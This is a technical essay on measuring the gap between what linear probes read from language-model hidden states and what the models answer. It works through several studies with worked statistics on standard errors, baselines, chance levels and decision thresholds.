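Yuchi and colleagues provide the figures to check this. They asked seven open-weight models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", with one number always in scientific notation. The models saw one worked example. The probes trained on 8,000 pairs and read the last token of the prompt, without the example. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, adjusting their weights on the same 8,000 pairs, and asked again. In a second version, they added the probe's error to the quantity that training minimises, so that training also improved what the probe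 could read. Accuracy on 1,600 new pairs was as follows:

| Model | Answer, one example (%) | Probe (%) | Answer after fine-tuning (%) | Answer after fine-tuning with probe loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
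| Mistral 7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |
| **Average** | **57.33** | **96.44** | **91.61** | **94.83** |

The average gap is 39.1 points before fine-tuning and 4.8 points after. Fine-tuning the model's answers on the same labels as the probe therefore removes about 88% of the gap. Adding the probe loss raises accuracy by another 3.2 points on average, but about half of that comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 falls slightly.

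Some of the original errors came from the prompt. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the right answer in the example, and its choices reversed when Yuchi and colleagues reversed the example. Every model did better when given up to five examples, with the right answer alternating between positions. But the small models were still close to chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

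The probe scores are also less impressive than they look. Yuchi and colleagues generated the pairs separately for each length from two to nine digits. If both numbers in a pair have the same length and their first digits are evenly distributed, comparing only the first digits would be right about 94% of the time. The first digits would differ in eight of every nine pairs, and guessing would be right in half of the rest. The best probes score above 94%, but the weakest scores 93.5%. A text-only baseline that used the first digits would have shown how much the hidden states add.

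The probe may be doing the comparison itself. If the last hidden state contains the sizes of both numbers, the probe can subtract one from the other with a weighted sum, and the sign of the result gives the answer. Yuchi and colleagues think that four of the models make the comparison internally, because a probe trained to compare the numbers did much better on close pairs than comparing two separate size estimates. This is some evidence for their view, but this probe could also have done better because it can learn to use finer details than one trained to estimate sizes.

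### Does fine-tuning reveal the skill or teach it?

The original gap was real if fine-tuning only taught the models to express a comparison they could already make, but if it taught them to compare, their first answers may have reflected a lack of skill. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that improved performance alone can't show which happened.

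The speed of learning is better evidence. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model has to absorb from its training data:

excess = (total loss on *n* training examples, each measured before the model learns from it) − *n* × (average loss of the trained model on new examples)

Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops after 20 examples, so its excess is 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. The second model's loss drops after 4,000 examples, so its excess is 3,600 bits. The models match in score before and after training, but the first is much more likely to have had the skill already. A small excess doesn't prove this, since a simple new rule may also take few examples to learn, and some of the early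 improvement may come from learning the answer format.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes learning harder instead, by training only a random fraction of a model's parameters, typically for 100 steps. It divides the resulting score by the score from training all of them, and does the same with control models of similar size that supposedly lack the behaviour. If the model under test learns the behaviour with fewer parameters than the controls need, it probably already had some of it.

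Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all 8,000 pairs three times, for about 1,500 updates, which is enough to teach a simple comparison from scratch. The improvement from a handful of examples suggests that the models already had some of the skill, while the failures on close pairs suggest that fine-tuning taught the rest. They report accuracy only at the end of training. Accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 training pairs would have helped to show how much fine-tuning taught.

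Adding more examples to the prompt is an easier way to reduce the imbalance, but it doesn't always work. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), it did not help overall and tended to worsen detection of harmful content.

### Taking the labels away from the probe

The imbalance also disappears if the probe gets no labels. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe on questions that ask which of two texts is better. They gave the model each question twice, followed once by a statement that Choice 1 was better and once by a statement that Choice 2 was. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final "1" or "2", subtracted the average state for that ending, and took the difference between the two results for each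 question. The probe is the direction in which these differences vary most (their first principal component). It works if the main remaining difference is whether the model represents the statement as correct.

On chatbot answers ranked by people, the label-free probe had an F1 of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false positives. A probe trained on labels did about equally well. On six other datasets, covering text quality and common sense, the label-free probes beat the models' own choices for all but the smallest of 15 models. The comparison was fairly even because neither method used labels, both needed two runs per question, and the prompts gave the options in both orders to cancel any position preference. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's direction hardly depended on the data used to find it. Label-free probes fitted to any of the other five datasets scored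 0.98 or 0.99 at choosing the more sensible ending for a story, while probes trained with labels ranged from 0.71 to 0.99.

This is good evidence that labels don't account for the whole gap, though they can account for most of it. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the label-free method beat the models' answers by 4.0 points and the labelled probe beat them by 16.5.

Label-free probes also have weaknesses. A principal component has no built-in sign, so the experimenter must decide which end means "Choice 1". The largest difference between the states may also reflect something other than the judgement. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) therefore compares such probes with a random direction as the baseline and a labelled probe as the ceiling. The task also differs slightly between the model and the probe of Maiya and colleagues, because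 the probe reads the state after an answer is already in the text, whereas the model has to choose one.

Maiya and colleagues also compared labelled probes with fine-tuned Gemma 2 models, using 5,000 labels for each. The probes did better at all three model sizes, especially on text quality. In the number comparisons, however, fine-tuning nearly matched the probes. The results may differ because these models went through their examples only once, and because judging qualities such as "coherence" may take more labels than arithmetic does.

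Even if a probe outperforms the model's own answers in a fair comparison, the model may not use the information the probe reads. When Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer, the models' F1 on the chatbot comparisons changed by no more than 0.03.

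## Calculating the gap between probe and answer

The probe–answer gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers on the same items. Items that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, so

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

where *b* is the number of items that only the probe got right, *c* is the number that only the model got right, and *n* is the total. Ding and Zhang use the same difference in their causal study and take a gap near or below zero to mean that the test found no mismatch. An experimenter should report *b* and *c* as well as the gap. On 100 items, 20 − 0 and 40 − 20 both give 20 points, but in the second case the model also gets 20 items right that the probe misses.

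### Scoring both sides the same way

A probe and a model's answers can be equally accurate but seem to differ if the experimenter scores them with different metrics. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.80, and its scores for true and false items follow two bell curves of equal width. Its best possible accuracy on balanced items is then about 72%. If the model's answers are also right 72% of the time, comparing 0.80 with 72% wrongly suggests an 8-point gap.

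Villuri and colleagues use AUC for both the probe and the model's answers, which is better but still slightly favours the probe. A Yes/No answer has only two values, so its AUC is the average of its accuracy on positive items and its accuracy on negative items, while the probe's AUC uses every gradation in its score. It is fairer to compare the probe's Yes/No verdicts with the model's answers, or the probe's scores with the model's margins.

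Other kinds of answer need other measures, again the same for the probe and the answer. *RepProbe* (2026) tests whether video models can count repeated actions, and scores both by the average size of their errors and by how often they come within one of the right count. Since a smaller error is better, the gap on the first measure is the answer's error minus the probe's.

The size of the gap also depends on how often guessing succeeds. A Yes/No question leaves less room for a gap than a question with eight options, and dividing the gap by (1 − chance) makes the two comparable. When some labels are more common than others, "chance" means the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

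The rule for replies that don't parse can vary with the measure, as long as the same rule applies to both sides of the comparison. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a paper on order effects in multiple-choice tests, counts these replies as wrong when it compares the accuracy of two methods. For measures that need an answer, it keeps only the questions that both methods answered.

### A table worked by hand

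*Structured but Silent* tests whether a model can tell what kind of tool a request would need. Each request has three yes/no labels, called axes: Source (whether it needs outside information, such as a flight schedule), Transformation (whether it needs a calculation or comparison), and World Effect (whether it would change something, for example by making a booking). "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no calculation, and changes nothing. The three axes make eight classes, with 115 test requests in each. A reading counts as right only if all three labels are right, so guessing would score 12.5%.

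The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each axis on 1,600 labelled queries and chose its layer using 160 others. To get the answers, they gave the model definitions of the axes and four worked examples, then asked for all three labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right on 94.02% of the 920 test queries (865) and the answers on 68.04% (626). Only the probes were right on 29.6% (272), and only the answers on 3.6% (33). Both were therefore right on 865 − 272 = 593 queries, and neither was right on the remaining 22.

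| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 593 | 272 | 865 |
| **Probe wrong** | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| **Total** | 626 | 294 | 920 |

The gap is (272 − 33) ÷ 920, or 26.0 points. In the bottom row, the model was right on 33 of the 55 queries that the probes got wrong (60%), not much below its 69% on the others. The model usually has the information it needs even when the probes fail, so a probe's accuracy is not an upper limit on what the model can work out.

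### How uncertain the gap is

A different set of 920 queries would give a somewhat different gap. To estimate how different, score each query 1 if only the probe is right, −1 if only the model is right and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference, which for right-or-wrong items comes to

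standard error = √(((*b* + *c*) ÷ *n* − gap²) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of the gap is √((0.3315 − 0.0675) ÷ 920), or 1.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from 22.7 to 29.3 points.

Miller recommends this paired calculation over treating the two scores as separate samples, because the same questions are usually hard for both models and pairing removes the effect of that shared difficulty. Pairing makes almost no difference here because the probes and the answers had few errors in common.

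McNemar's test also uses only the disagreements. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects quantitative reasoning, gives the statistic as (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*). If the two readings were equally good, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. For the tool queries it is 239² ÷ 305, or 187. For the 52 and roughly 30 disagreements in Villuri and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, it is 5.9. With fewer than 25 disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, switches to it automatically.

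#### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that the items are independent, and items written from one template or about one passage are not. Suppose a test has ten families of ten items. The probe is right on all of them, and the model fails every item in three families and none in the others. The gap is 30 points. Treating the 100 items as independent gives an interval from 21 to 39. But the experimenter has really seen only ten separate results, and Miller's formula for grouped items allows for this:

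standard error = (1 ÷ *n*) × √(sum over families of (total deviation from the gap within the family)²)

The three failed families each deviate by 10 × 0.7 = 7, and the other seven each deviate by 10 × −0.3 = −3. The squared deviations add up to 210. The standard error is √210 ÷ 100, or 14.5 points, so the interval runs from 2 to 58.

Real groups are rarely that uniform, but the effect can still be large. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a grouped standard error three times the ordinary one. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals in pairs, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. Paraphrases of the same question also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than single wordings.

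Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates the interval without the formula. The experimenter draws whole families, rather than single items, at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Each item's probe result stays paired with its answer. The experimenter then recalculates the gap and repeats the process until there are 10,000 gaps. The middle 95% of them is the interval.

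In *Structured but Silent*, 720 of the 920 queries came in 90 families of eight, and the researchers resampled whole families. Their interval, 23.4 to 28.6 points, is narrower than the 22.7 to 29.3 calculated above for independent queries, probably because each family contains one query from every class. If the same classes are hard for the model in every family, the families resemble one another more than random sets of eight queries would. Grouping can therefore narrow an interval as well as widen it, so the grouped calculation is needed to find out which.

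These intervals describe how the gap would vary with new queries if everything else, including the prompt and the probe's training data, stayed the same. Rewording the prompt can change a model's accuracy by far more than 3 points.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap for Llama 3.1 8B varies greatly between the three axes:

| Labels scored | Probe (%) | Answers (%) | Gap (points) | Gap ÷ (1 − chance) |
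|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.28 | 78.80 | 18.5 | 37.0 |
| Transformation | 97.28 | 88.80 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| World Effect | 99.24 | 98.04 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| All three | 94.02 | 68.04 | 26.0 | 29.7 |

The average gap on a single axis is 9.4 points. It grows to 26 points when all three labels have to be right, because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong and the model's errors mostly fall on different queries for different axes. After the adjustment for guessing, Source alone has a larger gap than the three labels together. The model has almost no trouble with World Effect, so it would be too broad to conclude that the model can't express what tools a request needs.

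The prompt may explain part of this pattern. World Effect has a simple rule based on the verb, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. The definition of Source is harder to apply. Setting an alarm for 17:15 needs no outside information, but buying an economy ticket from Los Angeles to New York on a certain date does, because someone has to look up which flights match. A probe can learn such distinctions from 1,600 examples, but the model had only four. Three of those were labelled "external" for Source, whereas the labels for Transformation were evenly split. The researchers could have checked for a bias towards "external" by changing the examples.

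The other three models showed the same kind of gap on all three labels together:

| Model | Probe (%) | Answers (%) | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Probe's lead over best text baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 68.04 | 26.0 | 23.4–28.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.50 | 59.67 | 32.8 | 29.8–35.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.78 | 69.46 | 25.3 | 22.4–28.3 | 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.50 | 54.35 | 38.2 | 35.0–41.3 | 6.5 |

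Probe scores differ by only 2.3 points between the models, while answer scores differ by 15, so Mistral's larger gap comes from worse answers rather than clearer hidden states.

#### What the words alone achieve

The last column uses the text-only baselines, which had the same 1,600 training queries as the probes but no access to the models. A classifier based on single words and word pairs scored 83.26%, one based on sentence embeddings 84.13%, and one that added short runs of characters 85.98%. The gap can therefore be split in two:

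gap = (probe − baseline) + (baseline − answers)

For Llama this is 8.0 + 17.9 points, and for Mistral 6.5 + 31.6. A simple classifier can get the larger part in each case from the wording of the queries and a set of labels. The larger part may show that the models don't know how the researchers applied the definitions, but it isn't evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond the wording. The first part, 6.5 to 8.8 points, is better evidence of that, although a stronger text classifier might reduce it. The same language models also generated and reviewed many of the training and test queries, so both kinds of classifier could pick up the models' habits of phrasing.

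The researchers wrote another 220 queries with misleading wording. One query asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and includes the number, so the word "current" wrongly suggests that the model needs to look something up. The probes got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of these queries, compared with only 36% to 39% for the baselines. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden states hold more than surface cues. But the researchers report the models' own answers only for the main test, so we can't calculate the gap between probe and answer for these queries, where it would be most informative.

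### Ordered grades: the strength of clinical evidence

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models can grade how well the evidence supports a medical claim. The study used 20,611 claims graded "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low", and 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It trained the probes on 14,425 of the claims and used 3,093 others for testing.

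Accuracy ignores the order of the grades, since it treats "very low" and "high" as equally bad answers when the right one is "low". A probe that gives each grade a probability can use the order. If the grades count from 1 for "very low" to 4 for "high", the probe's score for a claim is

score = 1 × *p*(very low) + 2 × *p*(low) + 3 × *p*(moderate) + 4 × *p*(high)

With probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the score is 1.9, just below "low". Tayebi Arasteh calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the true grades, and also calculated an AUC for each grade against the other three and averaged the four AUCs. The median AUC across the models was 0.718.

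Tayebi Arasteh got a stated grade by asking each model to rate the strength of evidence and reply with exactly one of the four grades, first without examples and then with two examples of each grade. A parser looked for "very low" before "low" so that it wouldn't read "very low" as "low". Replies without a recognisable grade counted as errors. Judging by the published figures, though, the comparison seems to have left some of these replies out. For Qwen3-8B, stated accuracy plus the gap comes to 45.7%, a percentage point below the probe's accuracy on the full test.

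The comparison dropped any model that gave a readable grade for less than half of the claims or chose one grade more than 80% of the time. That left 16 models without examples and 15 with them:

| Median across models | Probe | Stated, no examples | Stated, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 47.1 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Rank correlation with true grade | 0.342 | −0.034 | 0.075 |

The accuracy gap averaged 25.4 points without examples and 27.4 with them. In a typical comparison, the probe alone was right on 1,126 claims and the model alone on 354.

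#### The wrong chance level

Tayebi Arasteh compares these accuracies with 25%, the score for guessing among four grades. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims have the grade "low", so always answering "low" would score 48.5%. Only three of the 22 probes did better than that, and a fourth matched it, so the probes' accuracy is unimpressive by this standard. The stated grades score below 25% mainly because the models tend to give grades that are rarer in this test.

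The study also describes its gap as conservative because it leaves out models that could not give usable grades. This holds only if including those models would have made the average gap larger. A model that always replied "low" would have equalled or beaten most of the probes and made the gap smaller, while one that always replied "high" would have scored 2.5% and made it larger.

The rank correlations don't have this problem, because giving the same answer every time gets no credit for order. They still show a clear difference between the probes and the stated grades, and they are the better summary of this study.

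#### What the grades measure

About 96% of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically extracts the findings of randomised trials and estimates their risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh graded the quarter of trials with the best estimates "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A model that called a well-run randomised trial strong evidence would therefore always be wrong. A reader also can't judge the risk of bias from a claim such as "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces", which is graded "very low". The probe had thousands of examples to learn what goes with each grade, while the model had at most eight.

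None of the claims graded "high" are from Trialstreamer. Most describe medical practices that later trials overturned, and these have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for Trialstreamer claims. A probe can recognise them by length or style. If its AUC for "high" is close to 1, the other three grades must average about 0.62 to give 0.718 overall. This is consistent with the median of 0.599 that Tayebi Arasteh found when testing the probes within a single source.

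#### Mostly words, and not truth

A classifier that used only the words and characters of the claims had an AUC of 0.789, higher than the probe's for any of the 22 models, and adding the hidden states made it worse. The probes beat a classifier based on length, hedging words and word frequency, so they captured more than those features. But once Tayebi Arasteh controlled for the word-based score, the probes' remaining rank correlation was only 0.114 and was not significant for any model. In the split used for the tool queries, the first part of this gap is negative, so everything the probe gains over the model's answers is available from the text without a language model.

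This may also explain why the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the best probe. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to the surface of the text, which would make word-based cues easier for a probe to read.

A probe that relies on vocabulary should fail when the vocabulary changes, and these probes did. The claims use three grading systems, and probes trained on two of them and tested on the third had a median AUC of 0.520, no better than chance. When Tayebi Arasteh held out medical topics instead, the median was 0.580, but it ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. The cardiovascular score was perfect because the topic's claims matched particular sources and grades, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source. Testing only on that topic would have wrongly suggested that the probe transfers perfectly.

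Tayebi Arasteh argues that the signal is at least distinct from truth. On a set of claims with equal numbers of true and false ones at each grade, the direction that predicts grade had an AUC of 0.504 for predicting truth and was at 90° to the direction that predicts truth. This evidence is weaker than it seems. A near-right angle doesn't show that two signals are separate, since the angle was 89.3° on the original, unbalanced claims, where the grade direction predicted truth with an AUC of 0.842. In the balanced set, nearly all the "low" claims came from one source and the "high" claims from others. A probe could therefore predict the grade from the source alone, which carries no information about truth when each grade has equal numbers of true and false claims. The result does rule out that the probe is only detecting truth, but it doesn't show that the probe detects evidence strength.

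Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the signal is largely lexical but argues that the gap is still real, because the grade is recoverable and the models don't state it. That describes the numbers correctly and supports the study's practical advice not to trust the grades these models give. It doesn't support the idea that the models have judged the evidence but don't report their judgement. The probes are also less promising for their proposed use, flagging claims with weak support, than their median accuracy of 70.6% suggests. Flagging every claim would be slightly more accurate, since 72.9% of the test claims were weak.

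### A gap on one task and not on another

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes and answers on two kinds of analogy. In the rhetorical task, the model is given a phrase from one of 80 Latin sermons by Augustine and must find others in the same sermon with a parallel structure. In the narrative task, it is given a short story and must find others that illustrate the same proverb.

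Both tasks involve ranking a list of candidates, and the measure is mean average precision (MAP). For each correct candidate, the experimenter calculates the share of correct candidates from the top of the list down to that candidate, and then averages these shares. If the correct candidates are first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. MAP is the mean of this average over all lists.

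| Reading | Rhetorical MAP | Narrative MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, Llama 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Answers, Llama 1B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Answers, Llama 8B | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Answers, GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Answers, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small models represent rhetorical structure well but can't use it when asked, and that they represent narrative structure only weakly. The table seems to show a gap of 0.75 on one task and none on the other.

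A simpler explanation for the rhetorical gap is that the probe and the model had different information. Parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between two phrases scored 0.98, better than the probe. Adding the hidden states to the distance barely improved the score. The hidden states came from a run over the whole sermon, so they could reflect where each phrase was, but the researchers shuffled the candidates when they asked the models, to remove that clue. The gap could disappear if the probe had to work from the same shuffled list. The high scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a capable model can do the task without the positions, but they don't show that Llama's hidden states contain the information it would need.

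The missing gap on the narrative task is just as hard to interpret. When the researchers checked pairs of one right and one wrong candidate, the answers of the two Llama models put the right one higher only 49% and 45% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. A MAP of 0.35 can still look respectable because random orders do better when there are more right candidates. With *k* right candidates among *N*, a random order averages

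(1 ÷ *N*) × (*H* + (*k* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1) × (*N* − *H*))

where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. In a list of 20, that is 0.18 with one right candidate and 0.35 with five. So the small models' answers may have been guesses on both tasks, with different scores only because the lists contained different numbers of right candidates. If the probe's narrative lists had a similar make-up, its 0.35 was close to guessing too. A gap of zero between two readings that both fail doesn't show that the model expresses what it has computed, only that neither method found anything to express.

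## Telling a shifted decision threshold from missing information

A model that answers "Yes" to every item may have found no difference between them, or it may rank the true items above the false ones while every score lies above the cutoff. Villuri and colleagues tell these apart by calculating AUC three times on the same items: from the answers, from the margin and from a probe. When the answers carry no information, they distinguish three patterns:

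| Pattern | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | High | High | Moving the cutoff |
| Information missed by the output | Near 0.5 | High | Reading or changing the hidden states |
| Nothing found | Low | Low | Nothing |

The comparison works because the margin can't contain more information than the final hidden state, and a forced answer can't contain more than the margin (see "When and how to score the answer"). If the margin ranks items well but the forced answers are inaccurate, the cutoff must be wrong, and changing that one number should recover much of the accuracy. If only the probe ranks items well, no cutoff will help, because the model's output weights for "Yes" and "No" don't capture the information the probe found. If neither the margin nor the probe ranks them well, the information is either missing or in a form that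 a linear probe can't detect.

### The logic task

The arguments come from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which applies the same patterns of deduction to many topics, such as weather, education and sports. Villuri and colleagues used 30 patterns of 8 to 16 steps, each in 20 topics, for 600 arguments. Each prompt gave the premises as a numbered list and then a candidate conclusion. The model had to reply YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an altered one, for 1,200 trials.

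A language model made one alteration to each conclusion. In 527 cases it reversed a claim, for example by adding "not". In 46 it replaced one person or thing with another from the premises, and in 27 it swapped parts of the conclusion, for example by saying that the module built successfully and the application passed its tests instead of the other way round. Villuri and colleagues also altered 503 conclusions with fixed rules, in case the language model's edits had a recognizable pattern.

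Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 trials and all 503 extra ones, so the AUC of its answers is 0.5. The AUC of its margins is 0.887. A probe trained on 29 patterns and tested on the thirtieth, with each pattern held out in turn, reached 0.964. The difference of 0.076 between the probe and the margins has a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.096. The margins' gain over the chance level of 0.5 is 83% of the probe's gain, so most of what the probe can read also reaches the logits.

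Some of this ranking can be done without logic, because altered conclusions often sound odd on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, down from 0.962 with them. Negated conclusions were the easiest to spot without premises, with an AUC of 0.933. When the alteration only swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model compares the conclusion with the premises. These controls apply to the probe, though, so it is unclear how much of the margin's AUC of 0.887 comes from how plausible the conclusions sound.

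### How one number raises accuracy from 50% to 81%

The threshold offset is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins:

offset = mean(*m*) ÷ SD(*m*)

When the offset is zero, the cutoff is in the middle of the margins. Qwen3-0.6B has an offset of +4.6, and all its margins are positive. Villuri and colleagues again held out each of the 30 patterns in turn, fitting a new cutoff on the other 29 and applying it to the one held out. The fitted cutoff barely varied from 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

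Their figures are enough to reconstruct why. If the new cutoff is close to the average margin, the standard deviation of all the margins is about 2.93 ÷ 4.6 = 0.637. They also report how far apart the two kinds of conclusion are:

*d*′ = (mean margin of valid conclusions − mean margin of altered ones) ÷ SD within each group

For this model *d*′ is 1.72. The spread within each group is smaller than the overall spread, which includes the distance between the groups:

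SD within each group = 0.637 ÷ √(1 + (1.72 ÷ 2)²) = 0.483

The average margin is therefore about 3.35 for valid conclusions and 2.51 for altered ones. At these margins, the model typically gives YES about 28 times the probability of NO when the conclusion is valid and about 12 times when it is altered. The difference is substantial, but the model answers YES in both cases.

If the margins in each group follow a bell curve, the two cutoffs give these results:

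| Cutoff | Valid conclusions answered YES | Altered conclusions answered NO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2.93 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

At a cutoff of 0, the average altered conclusion is 5.2 standard deviations on the wrong side. At 2.93, each group's average is 0.86 standard deviations on the right side, which predicts that 80.5% of the group will be classified correctly, close to the observed 81.0%. The probe classified 89.8% correctly, so moving the cutoff closes 31.0 points of its original 39.8-point lead and leaves 8.8.

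Using the median margin as the cutoff also gave 81.0% accuracy. This needs no labelled examples, but the experimenter has to know that half of the conclusions are valid. Estimating the offset from a meaningless input, as Zhao and colleagues did with "N/A", raised accuracy only to 55.9%, and the estimates differed by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. A cutoff fitted to one wording of the question worked less well on others, with 77% to 83% accuracy when the two wordings had similar offsets and 63% to 75% when the offsets were two standard deviations apart.

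An offset doesn't show what the model is biased towards. As *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out, a single "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options. Reversing the options left all of Qwen3-0.6B's answers at YES, so position wasn't the main cause. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, the model still answered mostly YES. Of its 40 NO answers, 32 were to altered conclusions, as if it had ignored the negation. The model may favour the word "YES" or be inclined to accept any conclusion.

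### Why four worked examples do nearly the same

Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, almost exactly what the new cutoff achieved. Similar scores could have different causes, so Villuri and colleagues compared the margins of 1,120 trials with and without the examples:

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Positive margins | 100% | 52.2% |
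| Margin AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy, scored by first token | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples shifted the margins to suit the existing cutoff, which has much the same effect as fitting a new cutoff. The AUC hardly changed, so the examples did little to help the model distinguish valid conclusions from altered ones.

The examples did change the order of some items. The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79. It would have been about 0.42 if the examples had kept the two groups equally far apart but reshuffled the items within each, so much of the order within the groups also survived.

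Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any cutoff on its margins before reasoning could have achieved. Villuri and colleagues suggest that the reasoning adds computation. The reasoning might also have helped the model make better use of what it had already computed, since the probe got 89.8% from the hidden states before any reasoning.

### Larger models and the 113 missing answers

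The two larger Qwen3 models hardly needed a new cutoff:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced-choice accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with fitted cutoff (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Positive margins (%) | 100 | 46.5 | 53.1 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scored lower on logic than the 4B model in its written replies, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and counted as errors. It was right on 93.7% of the rest. Villuri and colleagues list the rise from 84.8% to 94.2% among the successes of their one-parameter repair, but restricted decoding alone gives 94.3%, so forcing a choice accounts for all of the improvement.

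The probe's lead over the margin shrinks to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, and both intervals only just exclude zero. Instruction training doesn't seem to cause the offset, because the 0.6B model already had one of +2.6 before that training. At the same stage, the 4B model had an offset of −0.2 and was right 91.4% of the time. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset disappears as models get larger, but two sizes in one model family are weak evidence for this.

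### Ninety prompts, and thirty that behaved differently

A model with no offset on one prompt can have a large one on another. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders, or 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations where the labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the offset grew in either direction (rank correlation −0.93) and was close to chance beyond about two standard deviations.

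Some of this correlation is arithmetic. If margins follow bell curves and their AUC is 0.979, as in the 4B model, accuracy will be about 92% with no offset, 69% with an offset of one standard deviation and 51% with two. The AUC stayed fairly constant across prompts, which is more informative. Depending on the model, it varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. Fitting a cutoff for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2.

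Signal detection theory, the source of *d*′, makes the same separation between how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of item (sensitivity) and where the observer puts the cutoff (the criterion, *c*). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives formulas that need only the answers:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) ÷ 2

*H* is the share of positive items that get a "Yes", *F* is the share of negative items that do, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With the fitted cutoff, *H* is 0.805 and *F* is 0.195, so *d*′ is 1.72 and *c* is 0. When a model always answers "Yes", both shares are 1 and *z* is infinite. The answers alone can't show whether the model distinguishes the items, so the experimenter needs the margins.

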